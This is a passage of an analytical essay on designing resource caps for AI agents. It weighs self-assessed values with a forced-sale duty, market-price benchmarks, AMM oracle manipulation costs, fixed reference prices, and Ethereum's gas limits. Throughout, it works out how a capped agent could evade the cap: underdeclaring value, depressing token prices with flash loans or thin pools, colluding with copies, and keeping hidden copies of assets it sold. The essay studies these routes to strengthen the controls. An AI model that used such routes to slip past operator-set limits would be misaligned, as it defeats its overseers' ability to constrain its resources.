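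We can't judge how accurate the declarations were from the toll's large revenue, and cargo is a much easier case than a patent. Officials could see the goods, merchants knew what they would fetch, and a captain who sold a cargo of grain no longer had it. The buyer was also the government that collected the toll, so it had the money to buy and a reason to look for understated values.

Classical Athens used an exchange instead of a sale. Rich citizens had to perform expensive public duties, such as paying for a warship for a year. Todd (2003) describes *antidosis*, a procedure that let a man chosen for a duty challenge someone he thought was richer. If the other man agreed that he was richer, he took over the duty. If he claimed to be poorer, the challenger could insist on exchanging all their property and then perform the duty himself. A jury could also settle the dispute.

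Suppose the challenger has 10 talents of silver, the other man has 12, and the duty costs one. The other man would have 11 left if he performed the duty and 10 if he exchanged estates, so he should accept the duty. He would prefer the exchange only if he had started with less than 11. Nobody has to work out either estate's exact value, and the challenger needs no cash.

A similar rule could let any agent at its cap exchange all its assets with another agent that claimed to be within the same cap. An agent hiding $15 million would lose it in the exchange. But the challenger would have to stake everything it owns on a guess about the other agent's wealth. *The Athenian Trierarchy* (Kaiser, 2007) models the warship duty as a game in which citizens don't know each other's wealth, and finds several equilibria, or self-sustaining patterns of behaviour. Citizens volunteer in some and not in others,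 so the right to an exchange did not by itself determine how willingly the rich paid.

The best evidence on accuracy comes from Taiwan. From 1954 to 1977, landowners there declared the value of their land for tax, and the government could take the land for public use at the declared value. *Self-Assessment of Takings Compensation* (Chang 2012) found that most owners declared less than market value. Chang considers this rational, mainly because the chance of losing the land was much lower than the tax rate. On the law blog *The Volokh Conspiracy*, he describes the overall result of his Taiwanese research as "systematic under-compensation".

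The tax formula predicts this when t is higher than q. A government that needs land for a road also chooses it mostly by location, so a low declaration may hardly raise the chance of a sale. In that case q′ is close to zero, and an owner facing a tax rate above q should declare as little as the rules allow. The same would happen under a cap if only the operator could buy and it rarely did. Opening the sale to everyone should help, because private buyers look for low prices.

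### Who would buy

A small cap makes it easier to find buyers with enough money. No declared value can exceed the cap, so nobody needs more than $10 million to buy any one of this agent's assets, however valuable it is.

Buyers can spot an underpriced token from a price feed, but finding out what a private program can do may cost more than they expect to gain. Suppose the investigation costs $200,000, and one program in a hundred is worth $15 million more than its declared value. The average gain from investigating is $150,000, so nobody investigates. Rallo (2018), in *Property is only another name for decentralized creation of knowledge*, objects that Harberger's tax also penalizes owners for investing in information about what their assets are worth. Under a cap, an agent that discovers a valuable new use for its software has to declare a higher value to protect the software from a forced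 sale, so it has a reason to keep the discovery quiet.

Posner and Weyl suggest letting a potential buyer freeze the price while inspecting an asset, for a fee of about 1% of the declared value. Without a freeze, the agent could raise the declared value of whichever asset a buyer was examining and lower the others. The fee also gives the agent a reason to declare higher values, because a competitor could inspect software declared at $10,000 for only $100.

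Posner and Weyl's scheme would also give outsiders a reason to search for assets the operator doesn't know about, because anyone may take unlisted property for free or report it for a bounty. However, outsiders would be unlikely to find a program on a private server.

Some assets are worth more together. Posner and Weyl imagine a painting in three panels, each worth $1 million alone but $10 million as a set. Losing one panel would cost the owner $9 million, because the remaining two are worth only $1 million together, so the owner would have to declare $27 million to protect all three separately. Posner and Weyl would let the owner list the set as one item for $10 million. A capped agent would also need to be able to group its assets, or a set that fits under the cap would appear to exceed it.

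Grouping assets does not help when an asset's value depends on something that belongs to someone else. Fennell, a property scholar, argues that such dependence makes Posner and Weyl's scheme unworkable as they conceived it. Her example is a home, whose value to its owner depends heavily on whether a factory replaces the house next door. An agent's data might likewise be valuable only while a partner keeps a particular model running, and neither the agent nor a buyer could set a sensible price without knowing the partner's plans.

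### What a buyer can take away

The duty to sell limits an agent only if a sale deprives it of the resource.

| Resource | What the buyer gets | What the agent can keep |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens, processors, buildings | The whole asset | The sale price |
| Private data | A copy | Hidden copies, and models trained on the data |
| Software and model weights | A copy, perhaps without the knowledge to use it well | Hidden copies |
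| Reputation | A brand or web address | Customers' trust in the agent itself |
| Skill and personal permissions | Nothing | All of it |

The operator could require the agent to delete its copies of any data or software it sells, but would have to check every machine the agent can reach. An agent that can keep a copy may even welcome the sale, since it gets the money as well. Skill has no sale price, so an agent can spend $5 million of capped cash on training and end up with a resource that doesn't count toward the cap.

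Skill also affects the value of things that can change hands. If only the agent knows how to run a program well, the program might be worth $5 million to the agent and $1 million to anyone else. The agent can declare slightly more than $1 million and keep the program, because no one else would pay that much for it.

For ordinary assets, the duty to sell solves some of the problems with quoted prices. The agent in the earlier example sold 20,000 tokens to push the price from $3 to $1, and its other 980,000 tokens then counted for $0.98 million. If the agent had to sell at that value, a buyer who expected the price to recover could buy all of them, and the agent would lose the tokens it had hoped to keep. If the price returned to $3, an orderly resale would bring the buyer about $2.55 million after market impact.

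A buyer who plans to resell won't pay more than this liquidation value, so an agent facing only such buyers can still declare less than the quoted price. But someone who wants to keep the asset may pay more. For example, the 51% stake in a company that counted for only $44 million at liquidation value would attract anyone who thought control of the company was worth more than that.

### Friendly buyers and short jobs

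An ally could buy the $20 million token for $5 million and let the agent go on using it. Posner and Weyl recognize a similar danger when there is only one plausible buyer, who can agree not to buy at a low declared value in return for a share of the tax saved. They expect such deals to be fragile because the buyer is always tempted to take the asset at the low price. Copies of one AI agent with the same goal might not be tempted.

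An auction would make this harder. When anyone claimed an asset, the operator could open the bidding to everyone, pay the agent only its declared value and keep the rest. The ally would then have to outbid strangers and pay close to $20 million for the token. An auction wouldn't help with software that only the ally understood.

The agent could also make its assets less useful to others, for example by rewriting the payment network's code so that the network pays fees only while the agent runs it. Posner and Weyl think such sabotage would seldom be worthwhile under their tax. If the tax rate is below the rate at which assets change hands, owners ask for more than an asset is worth to them, so they profit from a sale. Their reasoning doesn't apply to an agent over its cap, because that agent has to underprice something and loses money if anyone buys it.

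A duty to sell deters an agent from declaring too low a value only if the agent minds losing the asset, which may not be true of an agent that isn't seeking profit or needs the asset only briefly. Posner and Weyl would give owners a few months to hand over some kinds of property, so that a sale doesn't disrupt their lives. With a delay like that, an agent that needed $20 million of processors for a three-week job could declare them at $5 million, finish the job and hand them over on time.

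Immediate handover would prevent this, but it would also let a competitor interrupt honest work by buying the agent's processors. An agent well below its cap can protect itself by overstating their value. If it owns $2 million of processors and $1 million of other assets, it can declare the processors at $9 million. An agent close to its cap can't do this without exceeding the cap.

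## Can a price measurement be made too costly to move?

If an asset already trades, an operator can keep using its market price but measure that price in a way that makes the result expensive to move. The $10 million agent had to lose only $20,000 to push its token from $3 to $1 because the operator took the price from one market at one moment. The operator could instead average the price over a day or a month, take the median price from several markets, or give more weight to larger trades and deeper markets. If moving the result costs the agent more than the extra room under the cap is worth to it, the cap has weak independence.

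Financial firms have the same problem with benchmarks, the published prices and interest rates that other contracts refer to. It matters a great deal when the price is measured. *Principal Trading Arrangements* compares two prices a dealer could charge a client for a large order, the closing price of a trading period and the volume-weighted average price over that period. Charging the average can be the best possible arrangement, which is generally not true of charging the closing price. This fits the behaviour of the fund managers who bought more of the stocks they already held in the last minutes of a quarter.

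### How much each trade should count

Duffie and Dworczak (2014), in *Robust Benchmark Design*, work out how to weight trades when some of the traders want to move the result. An administrator wants to estimate an asset's true value from n trades, one by each trader. She sees the price Xᵢ and size sᵢ of each trade and chooses a weighting function f. The benchmark is

f(s₁)X₁ + f(s₂)X₂ + … + f(sₙ)Xₙ.

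The weights must add up to one on average, and she wants the average squared error to be as small as possible.

Each trader has an exposure R, which is the money it gains when the benchmark moves by $1 in its favour. It can trade s units at a price that is wrong by z dollars. This costs it γsz, where γ is 1 if the bad price is the only cost and higher if it also risks a penalty. The trade moves the benchmark by f(s)z, which is worth R·f(s)z. Manipulation therefore pays if, for some size of trade,

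R·f(s) > γs.

To deter everyone, the administrator needs f(s) ≤ γs/R̄ for every size, where R̄ is the largest exposure. But the weights have to average 1/n, so this is possible only if

R̄ ≤ nγE[s],

where E[s] is the average size of an honest trade. Since nE[s] is the normal volume of trading behind the benchmark, a benchmark can deter everyone only if that volume is large compared with the largest exposure.

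A capped agent's exposure is μH, where H is the number of tokens it holds and μ is the value it puts on a dollar of room under the cap. Suppose it holds 1 million tokens, 62,500 trade on a normal day, and γ is 1. The benchmark then needs to draw on eight days of trading if the agent values a dollar of room at 50 cents, or 32 days if it values that room at $2. These figures are rough because the model covers a single measurement, not a month in which the true price changes.

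Deterring all manipulation, even when the administrator can do it, may make the benchmark less accurate, because small trades must then get little weight even though their prices are just as informative. In one of Duffie and Dworczak's examples, with ten traders, the average squared error is 0.167 under a formula that deters everyone and about 0.16 under one that lets a fifth of traders manipulate. The most accurate weights are close to zero for tiny trades, which are cheap to fake, then rise with size and level off. If they kept rising, the traders with the most to gain from manipulation would make the largest trades and get the most weight.

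A trader can get around the levelling off by splitting a large order into pieces. If the administrator can't prevent this, Duffie and Dworczak find that the best formula of this kind is the volume-weighted average price. In another example, using this average reduces the share of traders who manipulate from 28% to 7% but raises the average squared error from 0.142 to 0.19.

Some of Duffie and Dworczak's assumptions don't suit a cap. In their model, traders are as likely to want a higher benchmark as a lower one, so the manipulations cancel out on average. Under a cap, every agent near its limit wants a lower price, so the errors would add up. The model also assumes that traders don't collude. The published version, *Robust benchmark design* (2021), identifies the one linear formula that resists a certain form of collusion, but copies of the same agent might find other ways to collude.

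Volume weights may not be the right choice. Jarrow and Li (2022) study an index in a market where a large trader can hide her trades among everyone else's. In their model, volume weights encourage manipulation, partly because they increase her price impact, and equal weights discourage it.

### The exact cost in a token pool

In most markets, the cost of moving a price can only be estimated from past trades, as with the square-root law. Some token markets let us calculate it. In an automated market maker, or AMM, people deposit tokens and cash in a pool, and a program trades with anyone at a price given by a formula. The most popular formula is the constant-product rule. If the pool holds x tokens and y dollars, every trade must leave

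x × y

unchanged, apart from fees. The quoted price is y/x.

Suppose a pool holds 250,000 tokens and $1 million, so the price is $4. An agent sells it another 250,000 tokens. The pool now has twice as many tokens, so its cash must fall by half, to $500,000. The agent receives the other $500,000 for tokens that were worth $1 million at the old price, and the price falls to $1.

Müller, Moumeni and Messaoudi (2026), in *Cost of Manipulation in AMM-Based Oracles*, give the general formula. (An oracle is a source of prices for programs that run on a blockchain.) Moving the price up or down by a factor of r costs

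C(r) = y₀(√r + 1/√r − 2),

where y₀ is the cash in the pool before the trade. Cutting the price to a quarter means r = 4, so the cost is y₀(2 + ½ − 2), or half the pool's cash. The formula leaves out fees and values the agent's tokens at their old price, on the assumption that the price elsewhere hasn't changed.

Now suppose the agent began with 5 million of these tokens, quoted at $20 million, and its cap is $10 million. After the sale it has 4.75 million tokens at $1 each and $500,000 in cash, so its recorded total is $5.25 million. It was $10 million over its limit and is now $4.75 million under it, although it still has 95% of its tokens. In general, if the tokens are quoted at V dollars before the sale, the recorded total falls by

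V(1 − 1/r) − y₀(1 − 1/√r)².

The cost of moving the price depends on the depth of the pool, not on how much the agent owns, but the gain depends mainly on the agent's holdings. The table shows what it takes to cut the price to a quarter of its original level if the agent starts with tokens quoted at $20 million.

| Cash in the pool | Agent's loss | Recorded total afterwards | Tokens the agent keeps |
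|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $0.5 million | $5.25 million | 95% |
| $5 million | $2.5 million | $6.25 million | 75% |
| $10 million | $5 million | $7.5 million | 50% |
| $20 million | $10 million | $10 million | None |

At least one trader has already manipulated a price because the gain far exceeded the cost. *Optimal Benchmark Design under Costly Manipulation* (Hernando-Veciana, 2025) describes how the trader used $10 million to raise the price of a token on Mango Markets, a lending platform. The trader then borrowed more than $116 million against the token, withdrew the money, and never repaid it.

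A deep pool makes large price changes expensive, but small ones stay cheap. A small fractional change ε costs about y₀ε²/4, where y₀ is the cash in the pool, so a change half as large costs a quarter as much but still brings about half the gain. With $100 million of cash in the pool, the agent could lower the price by 1% for about $2,500 and take about $196,000 off its recorded total.

The agent may not have to pay the full cost. It loses $500,000 in the example only if somebody else buys the cheap tokens before it can. If it buys them back immediately after the check, it pays $500,000 for the same 250,000 tokens and loses only the fees. It may not need money of its own, because some blockchain services offer flash loans, which require no collateral but must be repaid within the same transaction. An operator can make buying the tokens back harder by using the price at the end of a block,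 the batch of transactions that a blockchain processes together, because other traders can then buy the tokens first when the next block begins.

The agent might also have put the cash in the pool itself. If it supplied 90% of the deposits and withdraws them before the check, cutting the price to a quarter costs $50,000 instead of $500,000.

### Means, medians and depth

An operator who uses prices from several pools has to choose how to combine them, and Hernando-Veciana shows that the best choice depends on what makes manipulation expensive. If each additional unit of movement in a price costs more than the last, the mean is the hardest to manipulate. The cheapest way to shift the mean is then to move every price by the same amount, which would shift any reasonable benchmark just as much. If moving a price costs a fixed amount regardless of distance, the median is best, because moving one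 price a long way barely affects it. When both costs matter, the best choice is a trimmed mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest prices.

He thinks this explains why traditional benchmarks often use means while blockchain services often use medians. On a blockchain, every transaction has a fee that doesn't depend on its size, and flash loans can make the other costs negligible.

Müller and colleagues apply the constant-product formula to the same choice. Suppose three pools contain $1 million, $2 million and $7 million in cash, and an agent wants to cut the combined price to a quarter. If the operator takes a simple median, the agent has to move the prices in only the two smaller pools, which costs $1.5 million. If the operator weights the median by the cash in each pool, the agent has to move the price in the largest pool, which costs $3.5 million. If the operator uses a mean weighted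 in the same way, the agent's cheapest plan is to move the prices in all three pools, which costs $5 million.

Müller and colleagues prove that weighting by depth makes a median as expensive as possible to move by any amount, but they prove this for means only when the change is small. Once a single pool's price has tripled, each further increase of the same size costs less than the last, so someone who wants a much higher mean can concentrate on the smallest pool. To quadruple the mean in the example, they could multiply that pool's price by 31 and leave the other two alone, for $3.7 million instead of $5 million.

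A capped agent can't move a depth-weighted mean far through the smallest pool alone, because it wants a lower price and no price can go below zero. Even if it made the tokens in that pool worthless, the mean would fall by only 10%. Müller and colleagues' statement that a mean costs the same to move in either direction is true in general only for a single pool. Their cost formula implies that the cheapest way to lower a depth-weighted mean is always to move every pool equally. A depth-weighted mean therefore suits a cap better than a median does while every pool works properly, but a median would be safer if a software fault produced a false price in one pool.

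When other traders quickly buy in cheap pools and sell in expensive ones, all three pools end at the same price, and cutting that price to a quarter costs $5 million whichever formula the operator uses.

### Averages over time

Averaging the price over time forces the agent to keep it low for longer. Suppose the operator averages the price over 100 blocks, the pool contains $1 million in cash, and other traders restore the price after every block. To cut the average to a quarter of its original level, the agent would have to spend $500,000 in each of the 100 blocks, but its $20 million would run out after about 40.

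The cost of manipulating a time average can grow more slowly than the average's length. A manipulator who wants to double an average over n blocks can leave the price alone in n − 1 of them and multiply it by 1 + n in the last one. By the cost formula, this costs roughly y₀√n for a long window. With $1 million in the pool, it costs $8.1 million for 100 blocks and $98 million for 10,000 blocks, so a window a hundred times longer raises the cost only twelvefold. *Oracles in Decentralized Finance* (Aspembitova and Bentley, 2022) repeats the common belief that the cost grows in proportion to the length, a belief that Mackinga, Nadahalli and Wattenhofer corrected.

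This shortcut also works only for raising the price. One block in a hundred can lower the average by at most 1%, even if the price in that block falls to zero. The capped agent's cheapest plan is to lower the price equally in every block, so its cost grows in proportion to the length of the window. An operator who also worries about people raising the price could use a geometric mean, which multiplies the n prices together and takes the nth root. To double this mean over 100 blocks by changing the price in only one, a manipulator would have to multiply that price by 2¹⁰⁰.

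A median over time protects against a few extreme prices, but the agent can move it by controlling half of the blocks. In the example, this would cost about $25 million instead of $50 million.

All of these costs depend on other traders pushing the price back after every block. Aspembitova and Bentley note that in a pool with little trading, a wrong price may go unnoticed for longer. If nobody corrects it, the agent pays its $500,000 once and the price stays low for the whole window. A time average may therefore help least in thin markets, where an operator most needs it.

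An agent could also work with a block producer. A producer of two consecutive blocks can lower the price at the end of the first and buy the tokens back at the start of the second, before anyone else can trade. *ACon²* (2022), a proposal for combining price sources, cites research showing that such cooperation lowers the cost of manipulation even with a long averaging window. According to a forum post, *TWAP oracle extension to mitigate the risk of oracle manipulation under PoS*, large block producers on Ethereum became likely to get consecutive blocks after the network switched to proof of stake (PoS), a new method of choosing producers. (TWAP stands for time-weighted average price.) The lending service Euler stopped using time averages in several of its markets and switched to an outside source of prices.

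A longer average is also further out of date. Suppose a token's price doubles from $4 to $8 and stays there. Ten days later, the 30-day average is only $5.33. If the cap uses that average, an agent limited to $10 million could hold tokens worth $15 million. It can do this by moving its money into whatever has recently gone up, without manipulating any prices.

Better formulas can reduce this delay. *Ormer* (Bai, Cao and colleagues, 2024) estimates medians over two windows of different lengths and combines them to follow recent changes more closely. In tests on 4.13 million prices from token pools, the method reduced the delay by 49.3% and the average price error by 15.3% compared with an ordinary time average.

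For a cap, an operator could also value each token at its current price or its average price, whichever is higher. A price rise would then count immediately, while a fall would make room under the cap only if it lasted. However, a competitor could push the agent over the cap by briefly raising a token's price.

### An agent that doesn't mind the loss

Müller and colleagues consider a price source safe if manipulating it would cost far more than anyone could gain. For a lending service, an engineer can estimate that gain in money, for example as the most that someone could borrow against an overpriced token. For an agent under a resource cap, the gain is room to hold more resources, and nobody can put a monetary value on that without knowing the agent's plans.

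In the example with $1 million in the pool, the agent gave up $500,000 to reduce its recorded total by $14.75 million, or 3.4 cents for each dollar. If it wants room under the cap only to make money, that loss will deter it if it expects to earn 2% on the extra resources, but not if it expects to earn 5%. An agent that has to finish a huge calculation by Friday might give up half of everything it owns for the extra computing. A deeper pool or a longer average makes the room cost more, but may not deter such an agent.

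Duffie and Dworczak's condition has the same problem. The operator needs to know the largest exposure, but exposure is μH, and the operator can't put an upper limit on μ without knowing something about the agent's goals. The cap was supposed to work without that knowledge. If the operator knows that the agent cares enough about money to be deterred by trading losses, fines might deter it too.

Making an agent lose money when it moves a price won't necessarily deter it. Money is useful for almost any goal, but so is room under the cap, and the agent has to compare the money it would lose with the room it would gain.

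A better answer is that an agent can't lose more than it has. Aspembitova and Bentley use this reasoning when they judge a price source by how many people could afford to attack it. In a token pool, the limit is exact. If an agent sells tokens worth A dollars at the old price, it divides the price by

r = (1 + A/y₀)².

In a deep enough market, even an agent that is willing to lose everything can't hide much wealth by trading. If the pool held $1 billion of cash, an agent that sold all of its $20 million in tokens would lower the price by only about 4%, and it would have no tokens left for the operator to undervalue. It would hide the most wealth by selling about half. The price would then fall by 2%, and the operator would undervalue the remaining $10 million of tokens by about $200,000.

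With $1 million in the pool, the same agent could divide the price by 441. It would also choose which tokens to hold, so unless the operator excludes thin markets, it could use the shallowest pool it can find. A hundred agents that each hold 5 million of these tokens could also split the $500,000 cost and pay $5,000 each. An agent might also move the price with an announcement, which a trading budget doesn't limit.

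A holdings cap also does not stop an agent from replacing what it loses. An agent that earns $1 million a day could afford to lose $500,000 a day keeping the price down. Adding a spending cap may not help, because selling tokens too cheaply isn't a payment. To count the loss as spending, the operator would have to know what the tokens were really worth.

The operator also needs the true price to know the agent's budget. After the sale in the example, the agent's recorded total is $5.25 million, but at the old price it still has $19.5 million that it can use to move prices again.

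## Can the prices be fixed in advance?

An operator can keep an agent from moving the prices in its cap by choosing them before the agent starts work and never changing them. Suppose the operator of the $10 million agent fixes these reference prices on 1 January, at $1 for a computing credit and $3 for a token. In March the agent sells 20,000 tokens at an average of $2 and pushes the market price down to $1. Its other 980,000 tokens still count at $3 each, so its recorded total falls by exactly the $20,000 it lost on the sale, to $9.98 million.

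The weights stay the same whatever the agent does after 1 January, so the cap has strong independence. The operator doesn't need a deep market or an estimate of how much the agent values room under the cap. But the agent must also be unable to influence the prices before that date. If it already trades in December and knows when the prices will be fixed, it can push the token's price down on New Year's Eve.

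Reference prices also change the agent's incentives. Under live prices, it gains from a low token price. Under reference prices, a rise from $3 to $6 adds $3 million to its real wealth and nothing to its recorded total, so it has a reason to promote the token. If it succeeds, the recorded total will understate its real wealth.

### How far the true value can exceed the limit

Let w be the reference prices, p the current market prices, B the limit and R the largest of the ratios pᵢ/wᵢ. For any holdings h that respect the cap,

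p·h = Σ (pᵢ/wᵢ)(wᵢhᵢ) ≤ R × Σ wᵢhᵢ ≤ R × B.

The first inequality replaces every ratio with the largest one, and the second uses the cap. An agent that puts everything into the resource with the largest ratio reaches R × B exactly, so no tighter bound is possible.

If credits and tokens each have a reference price of $1, and the market price of tokens then triples to $3 while credits stay at $1, R is 3. Under a $10 million cap at reference prices, an agent can hold 10 million credits, 5 million of each, or 10 million tokens. All three holdings count as $10 million, but their market values are $10 million, $20 million and $30 million.

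If the agent bought its 10 million tokens before the rise, their market value reaches $30 million without any further action. If it held credits instead, it can sell them for $10 million and buy 3.33 million tokens, which count as only $3.33 million. Each dollar it moves from credits to tokens frees 67 cents of room under the cap, which it can fill from its earnings. The agent can't turn $30 million of tokens back into credits, because the credits would count in full and exceed the cap. But a holdings cap doesn't limit spending, so the agent could sell $1 million of tokens a day and spend the money on computing services the same day.

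The operator could set the limit low enough to allow for such changes. To keep the true value under $10 million when any price may triple, the limit has to be $3.33 million. The agent can then hold only $3.33 million of a resource it needs if the price hasn't changed, and only $1.11 million if the price has fallen by two-thirds.

A resource that didn't exist in January has no reference price. If its weight is zero, its ratio is infinite and the bound disappears. The operator could ban everything that isn't on the list, but then an agent whose job is to write new software couldn't do it without breaking the rule.

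### Correcting for changes in price

If every price doubles, prices fixed in advance still give the right relative weights. An agent capped at $10 million in old prices can now hold $20 million, but that buys only what $10 million used to buy. This is why statisticians add up quantities at old prices to separate growth from inflation. The weights become wrong when some prices rise more than others, a problem economists have studied for two centuries.

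Two nineteenth-century German economists, Étienne Laspeyres and Hermann Paasche, gave their names to the standard measures. Let p₀ and h₀ be the prices and holdings in January, and p₁ and h₁ those in June. The growth of the agent's holdings is

Laspeyres: p₀·h₁ / p₀·h₀

Paasche: p₁·h₁ / p₁·h₀.

The Laspeyres measure uses January's prices and the Paasche measure uses June's. A cap at reference prices limits the Laspeyres measure, since that measure's denominator, p₀·h₀, is fixed.

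Suppose the agent has 5 million credits and 5 million tokens in January, when each costs $1. By June the token costs $3 and the credit still costs $1. The agent sells 4 million credits, adds $5 million of earnings and buys 3 million tokens, which leaves it with 1 million credits and 8 million tokens. Its holdings have fallen 10% at January's prices, from $10 million to $9 million, but risen 25% at June's prices, from $20 million to $25 million. Irving Fisher's compromise, the square root of the product of the two ratios (0.9 and 1.25), gives a rise of 6%, but it requires June's prices, which the agent can move.

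The operator could instead keep the old weights and adjust the limit with a price index, which is the cost of a fixed list of goods at new prices divided by the cost of the same list at old prices. *The Early History of Price Index Research* (2013) credits Joseph Lowe, writing in 1823, with developing this idea in enough detail to be considered the father of the consumer price index. If the list is the agent's January holdings, the index is 2, so the operator might halve the limit to $5 million at January's prices. An agent with only tokens could still hold $15 million, while one with only credits could hold $5 million. No single correction can remove this difference, because it changes both figures in the same proportion.

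The index also depends on whose goods are on the list, so Lowe drew up separate family budgets for cottagers and the middle class. If the operator used the agent's June holdings as the list, the index would be 2.78 instead of 2, and the agent could change the index by buying and selling.

A more ambitious index from economic theory measures the change in the cost of achieving the same result. If e(p, u) is the least it costs to achieve result u at prices p, the index for a change in prices from p₀ to p₁ is e(p₁, u)/e(p₀, u). Suppose an agent needs 1 million tokens to use a network, and after that only credits improve its results. The token's price then triples from $1 to $3, while credits stay at $1. For a result that takes 1 million credits, the cost rises from $2 million to $4 million, so the index is 2. For a result that takes 9 million credits, the cost rises from $10 million to $12 million,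 so the index is 1.2.

Samuelson and Swamy (1974), in *Invariant Economic Index Numbers and Canonical Duality*, explain that the index is the same at every level of u only if the user divides each dollar among the goods in the same proportions however rich it is. In that case there is "an unequivocal measure of real output", as Samuelson (1972) put it in *Unification Theorem for the Two Basic Dualities of Homothetic Demand Theory*. The agent that needs a fixed number of tokens doesn't meet this condition.

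To use such an index, the operator would have to know what the agent is trying to achieve and how its needs change as it gets richer. The cap was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary. The operator could instead weight resources by its own standard, perhaps how dangerous they are, but the agent could get around those weights by trading, since they wouldn't follow exchange rates.

### Updating the prices

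Fixed prices go out of date, so the operator could update them regularly, for example by copying market prices into the cap on the last day of each quarter. The agent's trades can't change the cap's prices during a quarter, but they affect the prices used in the next.

Infrequent updates can even make manipulation more worthwhile. If the agent sells its 20,000 tokens on 31 March, the price falls to $1 and the operator records it. The other 980,000 tokens then count at $1 each until the end of June, even if the market recovers within a week. The agent loses $20,000 and gains $1.96 million of room under the cap for three months. An operator could make this more expensive by using a time-averaged price, but such averages have limitations in thin markets.

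A delay between measuring prices and using them removes the incentive to move them only for an agent that will finish before they apply. If March's prices apply only from July, an agent whose job ends in June gains nothing by moving them, but one that plans to be running in July could still benefit. Fixed prices therefore suit short jobs, where the operator can set them before the start and the agent finishes before they are badly out of date. The operator could then give a new agent new prices. But if the new agent is a copy with the same goal, the old one has a reason to lower the prices the new one will be given.

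A stricter rule would raise a weight when the market price rises and never lower it. The agent could then tighten its own cap by trading but never loosen it. However, every temporary spike to a new high would tighten the cap permanently. If a competitor drove the token from $3 to $30 for an afternoon, an agent with a $10 million cap could never again hold more than about 333,000 tokens, even after the price returned to $3 and they were worth only $1 million.

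An outside official could ignore an obviously false price. The agent would then gain less from crudely manipulating the market and more from persuading the official, for example with evidence that a resource has become cheap. If the official relies on market prices, the agent's trades still affect the result.

### Ethereum's gas limit

Ethereum, a blockchain on which people run programs, has had a joint cap with fixed weights since 2015. Thousands of computers, called nodes, repeat every step of these programs, so the network has to limit the work that arrives at once. Each operation uses a set amount of gas, a unit that covers computation, storage and bandwidth together. If users perform operation i a total of qᵢ times in a block, and each one uses wᵢ units of gas, the block must satisfy

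w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + … + wₙqₙ ≤ L.

L is 60 million, and a new block arrives every 12 seconds. The price users pay for gas changes with demand, but it multiplies every weight equally. The weights change only when developers write new rules and the nodes adopt them. Users cannot alter them by trading or running programs.

The fixed weights were still open to abuse, because attackers could exploit one that was too low without having to change it. The ratio bound applies here if pᵢ is the real burden of an operation instead of its market price, and for some operations that burden was far greater than the gas they used. According to *A Survey on the Security of Blockchain Systems* (2018), one operation that made nodes read from disk used only 20 units of gas, so a single transaction could repeat it more than 50,000 times. In 2016 attackers flooded the network with it.

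Developers responded with Ethereum Improvement Proposal 150 (EIP-150), which raised the gas for seven operations that use the disk heavily. The gas for the operation the attackers had used rose from 20 to 700. If 700 was about right, a block full of that operation had been imposing 35 times the burden its gas total suggested.

*An Adaptive Gas Cost Mechanism for Ethereum* (2017) questioned whether the new weights were safe and proposed making an operation more expensive when people run it unusually often. Users could then raise the weights through their own activity, so the weights would no longer be independent. *Empirically Analyzing Ethereum's Gas Mechanism* (2019) reported that gas still reflected disk use poorly and that the problem was getting worse. One likely reason is that stored data keeps growing and finding an item takes longer, so a weight can go out of date even if nobody manipulates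 it.

In *Broken Metre*, Daniel Perez and Benjamin Livshits also compared gas with other resources, and found very little correlation between the gas a program used and the processor time or memory it needed. They then used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines the most successful of many attempts, to search for programs that kept nodes busy for as long as possible per unit of gas. It found programs that ran many times more slowly than typical ones. An agent could search a list of reference prices in much the same way, and more easily, because it would only need to compare the list with current market prices.

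The developers have kept correcting the weights. *EVM Workloads in the Wild* (2026) mentions two more rounds of changes and finds that the mix of resources people use varies over time and between blockchains. Networks that copied Ethereum's weights ended up with imbalances because their users do different things. *EIP-8007* (Silva and Dietrichs, 2025) lists 18 proposals related to gas costs for the next upgrade, Glamsterdam, but developers will not adopt all of them.

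### From one limit to several prices

Fixed weights cause a second problem even if nobody attacks the network. *Dynamic Pricing for Non-fungible Resources* (2022) points out that pricing separate resources in a joint unit disconnects each resource's price from its supply and demand. When storage is scarce and computation is plentiful, Ethereum can only change the price of gas, which affects both, so it can't make storage more expensive and computation cheaper.

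On 13 March 2024, Ethereum began to limit and price some data separately from its other resources. The change was aimed at rollups, services that process transactions elsewhere and store the data on Ethereum. They could now store this data in units called blobs. Each block could use at most 30 million gas and hold at most six blobs, and gas and blobs had separate prices. Vitalik Buterin (2024) reports in *Multidimensional gas pricing* that rollups became 100 times cheaper and their transaction volume more than tripled, while the largest possible block grew only from about 1.9 to 2.6 megabytes. Under a single limit, the same discount on data would have allowed much larger blocks.

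In 2025 Ethereum raised its gas limit three times, which made gas cheaper. Using two of these increases, Wu and Leonardos (2026), in *More Meters or More Prices?*, estimate that a 1% fall in the price of gas raises the creation of new stored data by about 0.34%, the use of bandwidth by 0.23% and computation by only 0.12%. Raising the limit again will therefore change the mix of activity, and weights that suit the present mix will suit the new one less well.

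Glamsterdam will count new storage separately but keep one price for both storage and everything else, which will rise if either exceeds its target. In a simplified example from Wu and Leonardos, storage and computation have the same target. At the shared price that keeps storage on target, computation reaches only half its target. Raising computation to its target would require a price one-sixteenth as high, but at that shared price people would use far too much storage.

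The weight for storage is also effectively a reference price. Developers chose 1,530 units of gas per byte so that stored data would grow by 120 gibibytes a year (about 129 billion bytes) at a gas target of 75 million. When Wu and Leonardos simulated that weight at much higher limits, with targets of 180 to 250 million, storage grew by 288 to 403 gibibytes a year. Raising the weight brought growth back to about 120 gibibytes a year, but the shared price also rose and computation fell by up to a quarter.

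The simulated network did 4% to 34% more computation with a separate price for each resource, as EIP-7999 proposes, than with the best-adjusted single price at similar congestion. Storage stayed close to its target with separate prices. The forecast relies on only two past events, which gave very different estimates of how much computation increases for each 1% fall in price (0.01% and 0.22%). It also assumes that demand for each resource depends only on that resource's price.

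As of late November 2026, Ethereum had not made even the first of these changes on its main network. The Block's *Ethereum devs schedule Glamsterdam upgrade for Hoodi testnet on Dec. 15* (2026) reports that developers agreed to keep the separate count for storage but set no date for the main launch. CryptoPotato expects the launch in late January or early February (*Ethereum's Much-Awaited Glamsterdam Upgrade Finally Gets a December Test Date*). Developers had called off an October test after a security firm warned that the new weights could affect existing programs. Creating a program will use 183,600 units of gas for storage instead of 32,000, and one developer estimates that about 15,000 programs built around the old figures could have problems.

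An agent's operator would face the same difficulty. If an agent signs a three-year contract for processors that fits under its cap, and the operator then doubles the weight on processors, the agent is over its cap without having acquired anything more.

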